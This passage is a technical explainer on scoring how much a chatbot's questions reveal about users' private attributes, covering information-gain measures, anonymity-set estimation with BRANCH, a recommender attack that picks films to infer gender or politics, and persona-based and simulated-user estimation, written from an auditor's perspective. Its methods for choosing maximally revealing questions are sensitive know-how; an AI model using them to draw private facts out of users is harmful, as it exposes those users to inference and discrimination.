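For a user who has the disease and says "yes" to the toilet question, the gain in accuracy is log₂(10.8), or 3.43 bits, whereas the entropy-based gain for the same reply was −0.41 bits. For each of the 495 healthy users who say "yes", the accuracy gain is −0.15 bits, because the observer is now a little further from the truth. The false inference can still harm these users despite the negative gain, because the insurer would turn them away as well.

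If the prior is right, averaging the gain in accuracy over all users gives the EIG again. The measure becomes useful when the evaluator averages over the people at risk. Among users with the disease, 60% say "yes", which raises the observer's accuracy by 3.43 bits, and 40% say "no", which lowers it by 1.24 bits. The average gain is 1.56 bits, nearly a hundred times the EIG. *How to ask sensitive multiple choice questions* suggests a similar average that uses the logarithm of jeopardy, which gives 1.65 bits here. That average is infinite for the direct question, so the gain in accuracy is easier to compare across questions.

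An evaluator can score the accuracy of a single reply only if they know the truth about the user, as in a test with a simulated user (a language model told to answer as a person with given attributes). An auditor with real transcripts usually doesn't know it, but can still calculate the average accuracy for people with the disease, which requires only the reply probabilities. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone combine an attacker's beliefs with min-entropy to cover cases where the attacker's information from social networks or blogs may be wrong or out of date.

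| Measure | Morning or evening? | Do you have the disease? | Do you plan routes around toilets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG (bits) | 1 | 0.081 | 0.016 |
| Probability gain (percentage points) | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Min-entropy leakage (bits) | 1 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Largest ratio of posterior to prior | 2 | 100 | 10.8 |
| Average gain in accuracy for users with the disease, or with either preference (bits) | 1 | 6.64 | 1.56 |

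The first three measures rank the harmless question highest, and the last two rank it lowest. If the EIG were weighted by sensitivity, the weight would have to be above 12 for the direct question and above 62 for the toilet question for them to score higher than a preference about running times. For rare conditions, it seems better to report the average gain in accuracy for people who have the condition and the highest posterior that any answer produces. The EIG is still a reasonable choice for attributes whose values are all fairly common, such as age bands.

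### Identity and the people who match

Identity has as many possible values as there are people, so picking out one person among about eight billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 33 bits. The *anonymity set* is the group of k people who match everything known about the user. If they are all equally likely to be the user, log₂(k) bits of uncertainty remain, which is zero when k is 1. If a user is known only to live in a particular town of 64,000 people, about 16 bits remain, so the name of the town has revealed about 17.

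The initial uncertainty about a user's identity depends on how many people the user could be. If the observer knows that the user is one of two million customers of a running app, the uncertainty starts at about 21 bits, instead of about 33 bits for the world's population.

Owners of databases have long used a related standard, *k-anonymity*, under which each record has to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. They can check it by counting records. A chatbot user has no such database, and Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, set out to estimate k from the text alone. Their method, BRANCH, has a language model work out how many people in the world share the facts that a text discloses:

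k = n × p

Here n is the population and p is the probability that a random member of it matches every disclosure.

Estimating p in one go is hard, so BRANCH breaks it up with a *Bayesian network*, a map of which facts depend on which. The language model first puts the disclosures in an order. The order affects how easy the statistics are to find. For instance, figures for the share of tech workers who are women are easier to come by than figures for the share of women who work in tech. For each disclosure, the model then decides which earlier ones affect its probability and drops the rest. The result is a product of simpler terms:

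p = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | what X₂ depends on) × P(X₃ | what X₃ depends on) × …

One of the paper's examples is a mother who works in tech in a fictional town, Townsbridge, and has no landlord. BRANCH starts from the town's population and turns each remaining term into a query, such as the percentage of Townsbridge residents working in tech who are mothers. It can also split a query, so "no landlord" becomes the share of residents who own their home plus the share who live with their parents. The model answers from its own knowledge of population statistics and simplifies any query it has little confidence in. A short program then multiplies the results. With invented figures, 100,000 residents × 5% in tech × 20% mothers × 60% without a landlord leaves k = 600 people, or about 9 bits.

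The housing term in that product does not account for the woman's job. This keeps the query answerable but makes the result approximate, since tech workers may well be more likely than their neighbours to own a home.

### How accurate BRANCH is

Zheng and colleagues built a set of 220 documents to test the method. It has 180 Reddit-style posts, 130 real and 50 synthetic, and 40 real conversations between users and language models. A typical document has about four disclosures. Human annotators built their own Bayesian networks, looked up the statistics and calculated a reference value of k for each document. These values ranged from 1 to about 56 million.

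Nobody knows the true k for most of these texts, so the reference values are also estimates. To check the procedure, the annotators used it to estimate the sizes of 100 groups without looking at the census or university records that list the real sizes. Their estimates were off by 22% on average, while the census's margins of error for such groups averaged 25%.

With o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, BRANCH's estimates were within a factor of five of the reference value 72.61% of the time on the test documents (66 posts and all 40 conversations). When the same model simply reasoned step by step, the figure was 59.13%. The gap was wider for chatbot conversations (73% against 48%) and for texts with four or more disclosures (74% against 55%).

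A quarter of the errors in step-by-step reasoning came from ignoring how facts depend on each other. In one case, the user was autistic and had social anxiety. The model multiplied by 10%, the rate of social anxiety in the general population, instead of about 50%, the rate among autistic people. This made its estimate of the anonymity set five times too small.

Overestimating k, the size of the set, is the more dangerous error, because users then think they are safer than they are. For one document, step-by-step reasoning gave an estimate of 2.5 million people where the reference value was one. Across the two models tested, 28% of the answers from step-by-step reasoning seriously overestimated k, compared with 12% of those from BRANCH. Running BRANCH several times helps show which estimates to trust. In a trial with five runs on Reddit posts, it was right for 86% of the posts where the runs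 agreed fairly well and 49% of the others.

However, "within a factor of five" is a loose standard. BRANCH's average error with o3-mini was about two bits, so a typical estimate was off by a factor of four. That error is larger than the EIG of the phone question or either question about the disease.

The meaning of k also depends on the adversary. Zheng and colleagues assume one who may already know about the events in the text, such as a friend, so a k of 1 means that this friend could recognise the writer. A stranger on the internet may not be able to, because no public database lists who has social anxiety or who has just fallen out with a landlord. A chatbot's operator may be better able to identify the writer than either of them, since it can hold a user's account details and payment records.

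### From a document to a question

BRANCH scores text that somebody has already written. The version that scores questions is an illustration, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Suppose 8,000 people match everything that the runner has said so far, which leaves 13 bits. The chatbot asks which running club they belong to. Each possible answer would leave a smaller set:

| Answer | People who match | Probability | Gain (bits) |
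|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 | 87.5% | 0.19 |
| The large club | 900 | 11.25% | 3.15 |
| The small club | 100 | 1.25% | 6.32 |

Each answer's probability is its share of the 8,000, and its gain is the fall in log₂(k). The probability-weighted average gain is 0.60 bits. As with the disease, this average doesn't show how much the most affected people would reveal, so the evaluator can also report the size of the smallest set that any answer would leave.

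Errors of two bits need not overwhelm a score of 0.60, because the size of the starting set cancels out. The gain from an answer depends only on the fraction of the 8,000 people who would give it, which is a conditional probability of the kind BRANCH already estimates. On single statistics like this, o3-mini was off by about 17% on average, a much smaller error than for whole documents. The evaluator should therefore ask for the fractions directly and make them add up to one, because estimating k separately for each answer could produce groups that total more than the original 8,000.

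The number of lookalikes a user starts with still matters for judging the result. Revealing one bit is a small loss for a user with 8,000 lookalikes, but it identifies a user with only one lookalike.

A person's identity determines their true answer, so if everyone answers truthfully, H(R | A) is zero and the EIG about identity is H(R), the unpredictability of the reply. "What did you have for breakfast?" would then score very highly. That is right in principle, since few people ate exactly the same breakfast, but the answer helps only an observer who knows what people ate. An evaluator therefore has to decide which facts the adversary could find out and count only those when working out the sets. Membership of a running club would count for almost any adversary, because it often appears in published race results.

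### Attributes that overlap

Adding up a question's separate scores for age, health, location and other attributes usually gives the wrong total, because the attributes overlap. Suppose half the users of an app for walkers are 60 or over, and 80% of that half are retired, while none of the younger users are. The chatbot asks, "Are you 60 or over?"

The answer removes the whole bit of uncertainty about age group. It also reduces the uncertainty about whether the user is retired, as 40% of users are, from 0.97 bits to 0.36 on average, a gain of 0.61. The two gains add up to 1.61 bits, but this can't be the total revealed, because the answer to a yes-or-no question reveals at most one bit.

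The sum is too high because it counts the same evidence twice. What the evaluator learns about retirement comes entirely from what they learn about age. The remedy is to treat the two attributes as one, whose values are the combinations, and to calculate a *joint gain*:

joint EIG = H(A, B) − H(A, B | R)

H(A, B) is the entropy of the combinations of A and B. Three are possible here: under 60 and working age (50%), 60 or over and retired (40%), and 60 or over and not retired (10%). Their entropy is 1.36 bits. After the answer, the only remaining uncertainty is whether an older user has retired, which averages 0.36 bits. The joint gain is therefore exactly one bit.

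The same result comes from adding the gains in sequence. The evaluator takes the gain about age, and then only what the answer adds about retirement for someone who already knows the age group:

joint EIG = gain about A + gain about B once A is known

For the walkers, this is 1 + 0. BRANCH takes the same step when it multiplies by the rate of social anxiety among autistic people rather than the rate in the whole population.

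Adding up separate gains can also understate how much an answer reveals. Suppose a chatbot asks a user whether they and their partner could enter a race as a mixed pair, meaning one man and one woman. Half the users are men, 5% of couples are same-sex, and half of those are male. A "no" doesn't change the odds that the user is a man or that the partner is, so an evaluator who scored these two attributes separately would get zero for each. The joint gain is 0.29 bits, because the answer reveals whether the user is in a same-sex relationship. The evaluator could have listed that as a separate attribute, but the joint gain includes it even if they didn't think to list it.

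Joint gains get harder to compute as the list of attributes grows. Three age bands, 1,024 towns and 50 health conditions make more than 150,000 combinations, and each needs a probability. Even without those probabilities, an evaluator knows that the joint gain is at least the largest separate gain and at most H(R). For the question about being 60 or over, both limits are one bit, so the joint gain is exactly one bit. For the mixed pair, the limits are 0 and 0.29 bits, so an evaluator who found no gain for either attribute separately would still have reason to check the joint gain.

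## Estimating the gain from population data

The scores for the phone and disease questions used invented probabilities. To score a real question, an evaluator has to know how people with each value of the attribute would answer it. The most direct way to learn this is from data on people who have answered the question and reported the attribute.

### From a survey to a score

Suppose the chatbot tells the runner about a beginners' group on Instagram and asks, "Do you use it?" To calculate the expected information gain (EIG) about age, the evaluator needs a prior over age bands and a table of how each band answers.

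For US adults, official statistics supply the prior. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025), people aged 65 and over made up 18.0% of the population in 2024, and children under 18 made up 21.5%. Bowling Green State University's *Demographic Variation by Age Among U.S. Adults Aged 50+, 2024*, an analysis of census data, puts people aged 50 to 64 at 18%. That leaves 42.5% for ages 18 to 49. Dividing each adult group's share by the 78.5% who are adults gives a prior of 54% for ages 18 to 49, 23% for 50 to 64, and 23% for 65 and over, with an entropy of 1.46 bits.

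The answer table is harder to get. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found that 50% of US adults use Instagram, but a total like this doesn't determine the score. The EIG would be zero if half of every age band used Instagram, and 0.79 bits if all its users were under 50. The evaluator needs the rate within each band, from a survey that recorded both age and answer. The rates below are invented, but they average to Pew's 50%.

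| Age band | Prior | Rate of Instagram use | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 49 | 54% | 70% | 76% | 32% |
| 50 to 64 | 23% | 35% | 16% | 30% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 18% | 8% | 38% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.46 | | 1.03 | 1.58 |

The last two columns are posteriors, calculated with Bayes' rule as for the first-phone question. For the youngest band, the posterior after a "yes" is 0.54 × 0.70 ÷ 0.50, or about 0.76. A "yes" reduces uncertainty by 0.43 bits and a "no" increases it by 0.12. The two answers are equally likely, so the EIG is about 0.15 bits.

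Anyone can inspect what went into that score. A developer who thinks it unfair can dispute a particular figure, such as the 18% for the oldest age group, and asking more people over 65 would settle the dispute.

### Checking the table against real people

The evaluator can also test the whole table on people whose answers did not go into it. If the prior and the table are right, the average gain in accuracy about these people's true age bands will be close to the EIG.

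Suppose the evaluator applies the Instagram table to the users of a running app, who have the same mix of ages as the country. The older runners use Instagram more than the table indicates, so the true rates are 70%, 60% and 50%. The average gain in accuracy is −0.06 bits, so the table makes the age estimates worse. With the correct rates, the question scores only 0.02 bits. The table overstates the score for this app about sevenfold, even if it is accurate for the general population.

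Surveys also have gaps. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology Summary* (2026) describes a carefully run survey. The survey firm SSRS wrote to 19,860 US households, enclosing cash, and got answers from 5,511 adults online, on paper or by phone. The response rate was 30%. The survey ran in English and Spanish and excluded people living in institutions. Pew then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the population on age, education, ethnicity and several other traits. Weighting can't correct for differences between people who respond and people of the same age and education who don't.

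Samples shrink quickly once an evaluator divides them into groups. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for the full sample, but 8.5 points for the 230 Asian adults in it.

Such errors don't cancel out in the EIG, because any chance difference between groups looks like evidence. Even if a question has nothing to do with age, a finite sample will almost always show some difference between the bands, and the calculated EIG will be above zero. The average excess is roughly

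(a − 1)(r − 1) ÷ (2N ln 2) bits

for a attribute values, r possible replies and N respondents. With three age bands, 40 possible replies and 1,000 respondents, it comes to 0.056 bits, more than a third of the Instagram question's score. An evaluator who compares a detailed question with a yes-or-no question on the same survey data should subtract this excess first, or the detailed question will look more revealing than it is.

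A simple table also gives wrong results when the evaluator uses it for several questions in a row. Suppose the chatbot asks, "Do you use Instagram?" and later, "Do you have an Instagram account?" The second "yes" adds almost no information. An evaluator who treats the two answers as independent within each age band would apply the 70%, 35% and 18% twice, and the probability of the youngest band would rise from 76% to 88%. The same error can occur when the overlap is less obvious, because people who use Instagram probably also tend to use similar apps, whatever their age. Scoring a series of questions therefore requires a model of how a person's answers relate to one another.

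### Ranking films by what a rating reveals

Bhagat and colleagues used such a model in their 2013 recommender attack, which picks the films whose ratings best reveal a private attribute. They applied it to gender, age group and political affiliation, each with two possible values.

Their starting point was matrix factorisation, a standard method for predicting ratings. It gives each user and each film a profile, here a list of 20 numbers, and predicts a high rating when the two profiles match. To this they added a bias for each film and each value of the attribute:

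rating = match between user and film + bias of the film for the user's group + random noise

The first term accounts for personal taste, so that a user's love of action films isn't counted as new evidence of gender with every film. The second term is the evidence. The system learns both terms from users who have disclosed the attribute, then applies them to users who haven't.

Bayes' rule turns a new user's ratings into a posterior. With a single film and a prior of 50:50, the calculation is short. The logarithm of the odds that the user is a woman is

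(women's average − men's average) × (rating − midpoint of the two averages) ÷ variance

where the variance measures how widely ratings spread within each group. Suppose women give a film 4.0 stars on average and men 3.4, with a standard deviation of one star in each group. A user who gives it five stars has log-odds of 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78, which makes the probability of a woman 69%. A rating of 3.7, exactly halfway between the averages, would leave it at 50%.

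To choose a film, the system computes this posterior for each rating the user might give and averages the chance that its best guess would be wrong. It asks about the film with the lowest average, updates the posterior with the user's actual rating, and repeats until it is confident enough. For the film above, one rating would lower the expected error from 50% to 38%. This criterion is closer to Nelson's probability gain than to the EIG, but the same posteriors also give the EIG, which is about 0.06 bits for this film.

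Bhagat and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, MaxGap. It sorts the films once by the size of the gap between the two groups' biases and uses the same question order for every user, regardless of their earlier answers. MaxGap doesn't account for variance, so it can overrate a film that divides opinion within both groups.

### How well the ranking worked

The tests used three sets of real ratings. The last column of the table below shows the AUC (area under the curve) of the paper's classifier when it used each user's full history. For gender, AUC is the chance that the classifier assigns a higher probability of being a woman to a randomly chosen woman than to a randomly chosen man. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

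| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings | AUC with full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 6,000 | 3,000 films | 1 million | Gender 0.827, age group 0.825 |
| Politics-and-TV | 992 | 50 TV shows | 29,900 | Gender 0.683, party 0.748 |
| Flixster | 26,000 | 9,921 films | 5.6 million | Gender 0.650 |

After ten questions, the attack was 3% to 20% more accurate than the baselines, depending on the dataset. After 20 films, it came reasonably close to methods that used the user's full rating history. The gap is harder to judge on Flixster, where this classifier reached only 0.650 even with full histories, while logistic regression, another standard method, reached 0.861.

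MaxGap did about as well as the adaptive method for gender on MovieLens and for party on Politics-and-TV. It did worst for gender on Politics-and-TV, where the gaps between groups were smallest. These results suggest that when a few questions are strongly linked to an attribute, an evaluator can find them about as well with a list sorted in advance as with a search tailored to each user.

The paper's Entropy baseline started with the films whose ratings varied most. This amounts to ranking questions by H(R), the unpredictability of the reply, without subtracting the part unrelated to the attribute. MaxGap beat it over the first ten questions on every dataset, so the subtraction matters with real answers as well as in theory.

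Bhagat and colleagues also adapted two other classifiers to choose films by predicting one rating for each film, instead of averaging over all the ratings the user might give. On MovieLens and Flixster, the full method's AUC was 10% to 30% higher than that of the adapted classifiers. The classifiers themselves differed too, so the gain can't all be attributed to averaging, but Bhagat and colleagues warn that a single prediction ignores how variable the rating is and can lead to poor choices.

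Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the recommendations got worse by holding back ten ratings per user and measuring how well the system predicted them from the answers it had collected. The error was nearly the same as when the system chose its questions at random or by the Entropy method. The only visible exception was MaxGap, again for gender on Politics-and-TV.

All these results come from a simulation on old ratings, in which the system could "ask" users only about items they had already rated. About half of the MovieLens users had rated fewer than 100 of the 3,000 films. A chatbot that asked about the most revealing films in the whole catalogue would probably often get the reply "I haven't seen it." That reply is also evidence about the user, but the study doesn't measure it.

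AUC is a limited test for an evaluator who wants a score in bits, because it measures only how well the classifier ranks people. A classifier could rank them perfectly while giving every woman a 51% probability of being female and every man 49%. A score in bits depends on the probabilities themselves and on the prior, which the experiments set at 50:50 although MovieLens has 2.5 men for every woman. The true proportions lower the initial uncertainty about gender from one bit to 0.86. The method can account for them by adding one term to the log-odds.

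The same rating model can be used to protect users. *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (2014) proposes a "midpoint protocol" for answering such questions. In the model, the two groups' ratings differ only by a bias for each film, so shifting a rating to remove the group's bias also removes the evidence of which group the user belongs to. The paper proves that, if the model is right, no method could then guess the attribute better than chance. In tests on three datasets, the protocol made rating predictions only 2% to 5% less accurate.

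### Replacing the answer table with personas

Bhagat's method needs many people who have both rated the films and disclosed the attribute. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, reduce this need by having a language model fill in the answer table. They aim to choose survey questions that best predict a person's answers to other questions. They don't try to infer age or health, so their results bear on privacy only indirectly.

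The researchers begin with 2,058 personas from Twin-2K-500, an existing collection. Each persona is the profile of a real US participant who answered more than 500 questions about their background, psychology and behaviour. For every persona and every new survey question, OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini estimates how likely that person would be to choose each of four answers. The estimates form a very large table with one row per persona, which the researchers can build before anyone uses it.

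The method first represents a new user as a weighted mixture of all the personas. After each answer, it multiplies every persona's weight by the probability that the persona would give that answer, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. If two personas start with equal weights and would give the user's answer with probabilities of 60% and 20%, their weights become 75% and 25%. To predict another answer, the method averages the personas' probabilities using the new weights.

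An evaluator could adapt this method to age by adding up the weights of all the personas in each age band. The prior would be each band's total weight before the user answers a question, and the posterior would be its total afterwards. Because each persona combines many traits, this would also reduce the double counting in the two Instagram questions. This is only an illustration, because the paper's method predicts survey answers, not ages.

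Wang, Wu and Zeevi tested the method on WorldValuesBench, a collection of answers to an international survey about values. They kept 88,459 respondents and 91 questions with four possible answers each. Five randomly chosen questions were the targets, and the method could ask any of the other 86. They measured performance by log loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the respondent's true answer. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to all four answers gives 1.39.

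| Method, on 17,692 held-out respondents | 5 questions | 20 questions | All 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, each question chosen from earlier answers | 1.019 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Personas, same chosen questions for everyone | 1.039 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| Personas, random questions | 1.033 | 1.010 | 0.998 |
| Best conventional adaptive test | 1.044 | 1.015 | 1.005 |

The conventional tests describe each person by one to three hidden traits and need many real answers to every question. The personas beat them all at every test length in the table, but the differences are small. With five questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers improved on random questions by 0.014, or about 0.02 bits per predicted answer.

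With real people, the fixed list predicted better after 20 questions than after all 86. With artificial respondents, whom the researchers generated from the personas, the adaptive method was the best at every length until the questions ran out. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that real people don't match the personas exactly. The adaptive method can settle too early on the wrong personas and then choose questions that refine the mistake. An auditor who scores a long chatbot conversation with such a model faces the same risk, because each new score depends on the weights left by all the earlier answers.

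The table also needs realistic probabilities. The researchers tried replacing the language model's estimates with each persona's most likely answer plus uniform noise. With 10% noise and 20 adaptively chosen questions, the log loss rose from 0.984 to 1.399, slightly worse than treating all four answers as equally likely. Making the original probabilities sharper or flatter also made the results worse in most cases. Compressing the 2,058 personas into 200 groups made little difference, so an evaluator may not need thousands of them.

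The computing itself is modest. Running the adaptive method on all the held-out respondents took about 40 minutes on a laptop.

The personas reduce the need for answer data but don't eliminate it. The researchers used the answers of about 70,000 other people to set the starting weights for the real respondents. Wang, Wu and Zeevi also warn that a group with few personas will get low weights and poor predictions, and that the language model may fill in stereotyped answers for it. An evaluator would need real answers from that group to check for stereotyping, but may have turned to personas because those answers weren't available.

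### Questions the data do not cover

Population data suit an evaluator who has a fixed list of questions, such as a sign-up form. A chatbot can make up a new question in every message, and usually nobody will have run a survey on it. Even for the first-phone question, the polls of phone and device owners give people's ages when they got their first one, while the evaluator needs a table of phone models by current age band. The evaluator would have to commission a survey or borrow figures from a similar question.

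Both the rating model and the personas also need a limited set of answers, which an open question like "What made you want to start running?" doesn't have. The evaluator could sort the replies into "health", "company" and "a race", but labeling "my cardiologist told me to" as "health" would lose most of what it reveals about the user. Language models can work with the full reply, though their estimates need separate checks.

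Even a large survey includes few people with a rare attribute. If 1% of people have a bowel disease, a sample the size of Pew's would include about 55 of them. The estimate that 60% of them plan their routes around toilets would then have a margin of error of at least 13 points. A more reliable figure would have to come from a study of patients, and the evaluator would still need a separate figure for people without the disease.

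Population data can also leave some people out altogether. Bhagat and colleagues divided MovieLens users into ages 18 to 35 and 36 to 65, so their model has no category for a 70-year-old and would place one in a younger group. In a survey that runs only in English and Spanish, hardly anyone will say that they read the news only in Vietnamese. Those people would then barely affect the score for "Which language do you read the news in?", even though their answers reveal the most.

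## Estimating the gain with language models

Surveys don't cover most of the questions a chatbot might ask, but a language model can answer any of them in the role of almost any person. An evaluator can have these simulated users reply to the chatbot, then use an *inference model*, which reads the conversation and estimates the user's attributes, to measure how much each reply reveals. The parts of this method have published precedents, but their combination here is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have tested it on chatbot questions.

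### From a profile to a score

To score the first-phone question for age, the evaluator goes through four steps:

1. Draw profiles from population data, so that 30% are under 30, 40% are 30 to 49 and 30% are 50 or over. Each profile also includes facts such as a job and a home region.
2. Have a language model answer the question as each of these people would.
3. Show the question and the answer, but not the profile, to the inference model, which gives a probability for each age band.
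4. Compare the probability of the true band with its prior, and average the result over all the simulated users.

Suppose a simulated user aged 34 replies, "My brother's old Sony Ericsson." The inference model then assigns probabilities of 15%, 65% and 20% to the three age bands. The user's true band, the second, started at 40%, so the estimate is now log₂(0.65 ÷ 0.40) = 0.70 bits more accurate. This gain in accuracy is the same quantity as in the disease example. Its average is the expected information gain (EIG) if the inference model's probabilities are right.

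The evaluator should also read some of the replies. A model playing a 34-year-old may write "as a 34-year-old", which would make any question look as revealing as "How old are you?"

### Predicting answers or predicting attributes

These steps predict the attribute from the answer. The evaluator could also predict the answer from the attribute, by asking a model how likely people in each age band are to name a smartphone, a keypad mobile or a landline. The model's estimates fill in the answer table, and the rest of the calculation is the same as with survey data.

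*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model that first picks the unknown and then predicts the answer generally implies different joint probabilities from one that starts with the answer. The two directions can therefore give different EIGs, though they would give the same EIG if the probabilities were consistent.

The BED-LLM method predicts answers. In its games of 20 Questions, the model has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing. On each turn, the model lists candidates, discards those that contradict earlier answers, and proposes several questions. For each question and candidate, BED-LLM gets the model's probability of a "yes". A question's score is the entropy of the average of these probabilities across candidates, minus the average of their entropies. This equals H(R) − H(R | A), with the hidden target as A.

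The paper illustrates this with a game about a famous person. The two terms are 0.97 and 0.17 bits for "Is this person European?", so the question scores 0.80 bits. They are 0.89 and 0.88 bits for "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?", which therefore scores only 0.01. This second score is low for the same reason that the breakfast question reveals little about age.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 targets of each kind. On average, BED-LLM found the target 37.4 percentage points more often than the same model simply told to ask good questions. They also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the success rates were:

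| How the model chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EIG, predicting answers from targets | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| H(R) only | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full EIG, predicting targets from answers | 70% | 55% | 26% |
| Own judgement of which candidate question was most informative | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| No scoring | 45% | 45% | 34% |

The method in the fourth row is the closest to asking a model to rate a chatbot's question directly. It takes little compute and did better than no scoring, so it could serve as a first filter. But it did much worse than the calculation, and a rating such as "7 out of 10" can't be converted into bits. The table reports success in a game, so it doesn't show that any of the scores were accurate.

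BED-LLM measures how much an answer reveals about the user's whole profile. To score what it reveals about a single attribute, such as age, the evaluator has to average the answer probabilities within each age band before taking the entropies. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 detailed profiles and is scoring the question "Do you take sugar in your tea?" If each profile makes the answer nearly certain and half the people take sugar, the unmodified score is close to one bit. If half of every age band takes sugar, the score for age is zero.

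The third row may also be misleading for privacy. Choudhury and colleagues recommend measuring uncertainty on whichever side is simpler, because a language model's entropy over long, free-form text means little. In 20 Questions the simpler side is the answer, which is "yes" or "no", while the target could be almost anything. An age band has only three possible values and the answer can be any sentence, so by their reasoning it is better to predict the attribute. Part of the problem in the game was that the model kept proposing the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh, which matters less when it only has to divide probability among three bands.

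### Training a model to ask informative questions

BED-LLM repeats its calculation on every turn. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) did the calculation during training instead. They rewarded two small models for asking questions with a high EIG and for guessing the target. The 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate on animals and plants that were not used in training. The 14-billion-parameter model improved by 4.2 and 1.8 percentage points.

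The trained models ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM because they no longer calculated scores during the game. A chatbot trained this way to learn about its users would also leave no scores in its logs, so an auditor would have to calculate them from outside the chatbot.

Hartmann and colleagues also ran their own version of BED-LLM. With the larger model, it beat their method on plants but did worse than the untrained model on animals, so the benefit of the calculation may depend on the model and the implementation.

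### Thirty users and thirty answers

Both game-playing methods use a short list of possible answers. Open questions cause a serious error if the evaluator simply counts replies.

Suppose 30 simulated users answer the question "What kind of soup do you like?", and taste in soup is unrelated to age. Nine users are under 30, twelve are 30 to 49, and nine are 50 or over. No two replies are worded identically; one user writes "tomato" and another writes "tomato, from a tin". If an evaluator treats each wording as a separate reply, each reply comes from a single user and so seems to identify that user's age band with certainty. H(A | R) is then zero, and the question scores the full 1.57 bits.

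The correction for small survey samples doesn't solve this. With 30 replies and 30 users it subtracts 1.39 bits, which still leaves 0.18 bits for a question that reveals nothing. The formula is an approximation that becomes inaccurate when each reply occurs just once.

One remedy is to group equivalent answers. If the evaluator sorts the soups into three kinds, the average excess falls to about 0.10 bits with 30 users and 0.01 with 300. Whoever sorts the answers must not see the users' ages, or they may create a group for "soups that older people like". Grouping can also discard evidence, since "the broth my grandson makes me" is much stronger evidence of age than "broth".

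The other remedy is the score from the four steps, which needs no groups. It can be written as a lower limit on the EIG:

EIG ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a | r)

Here q(a | r) is the probability that the inference model gives to the user's true age band, a, after reading the reply, r. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces this bound to Barber and Agakov (2003) and notes that it is practical when the entropy of the unknown variable is known. The evaluator knows H(A), the entropy of the age band, because they chose the profiles.

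A sensible inference model would leave the bands at 30%, 40% and 30% after any ordinary reply about soup. The average logarithm is then −1.57, and the score is zero. The wording of the replies doesn't affect the score, because the model bases its estimate on each reply's meaning and isn't given the ages of the other 29 users.

If the inference model always gave the correct posterior, p(a | r), the right-hand side would equal H(A) − H(A | R), which is the EIG. Using q instead lowers the result by the average of log₂(p ÷ q). That amount is the relative entropy between p and q, averaged over the replies. It can't be negative, so the right-hand side is a lower limit on the EIG. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) proves this and shows that the two sides are equal only when q matches p.

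The limit applies to the true average, and the average from a small sample can differ from that by chance. For the phone question, even with a perfect inference model, the standard error is about 0.18 bits with 30 random users and 0.03 with 1,000. Thirty users are enough to distinguish "How old are you?" from the soup question, but not a score of 0.58 from one of 0.40.

### The score depends on the inference model

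The table below shows the results of three imaginary inference models on the phone question, using the same invented answer rates as before. Each cell in the middle columns gives the probabilities for ages under 30, 30 to 49, and 50 and over.

| Inference model | Smartphone | Keypad mobile | Landline only | Fall in its own entropy (bits) | Lower limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84/14/2 | 11/63/26 | 0/12/88 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
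| Cautious | 60/30/10 | 25/45/30 | 10/20/70 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Overconfident | 98/1/1 | 1/98/1 | 1/1/98 | 1.41 | −0.24 |

An evaluator who measured only how certain each model became would score the overconfident model highest. Comparing that model's probabilities with the true age bands reveals its overconfidence. Because the expected information gain is never negative, a negative lower bound on it is valid but provides no information about the question.

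A stronger inference model gives a higher limit because its probabilities are closer to the correct posterior. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) identifies the gap between the limit and the true gain as exactly the average relative entropy between the correct posterior and the model's probabilities. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a question is harmless, because the inference model may have failed to use a clue that a better model could use, such as the mention of a brand that was sold for only two years.

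It helps to treat the score as the information that a particular inference model can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this precise by comparing how well a limited set of models can predict something with and without the information. An evaluator should therefore always name the inference model next to the score. If several models are available, the highest of their limits is the closest to the EIG, provided the sample is large enough to rule out a lucky result.

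The inference model also needs the prior. If it treated most chatbot users as young and answered 60/30/10 after every reply about soup, the question would score −0.34 bits. The evaluator can state the prior in the prompt and check that the model's average answer matches it.

### Whether models follow Bayes' rule

An inference model has to combine the prior with the evidence in the reply. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how well language models do this. They first checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent. Giving A a 60% chance and B a 50% chance is inconsistent if A and B can't both happen, and someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against both at those odds.

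When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate chats, the answers were inconsistent in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4 31B. An evaluator should therefore ask for the probabilities of all age bands at once.

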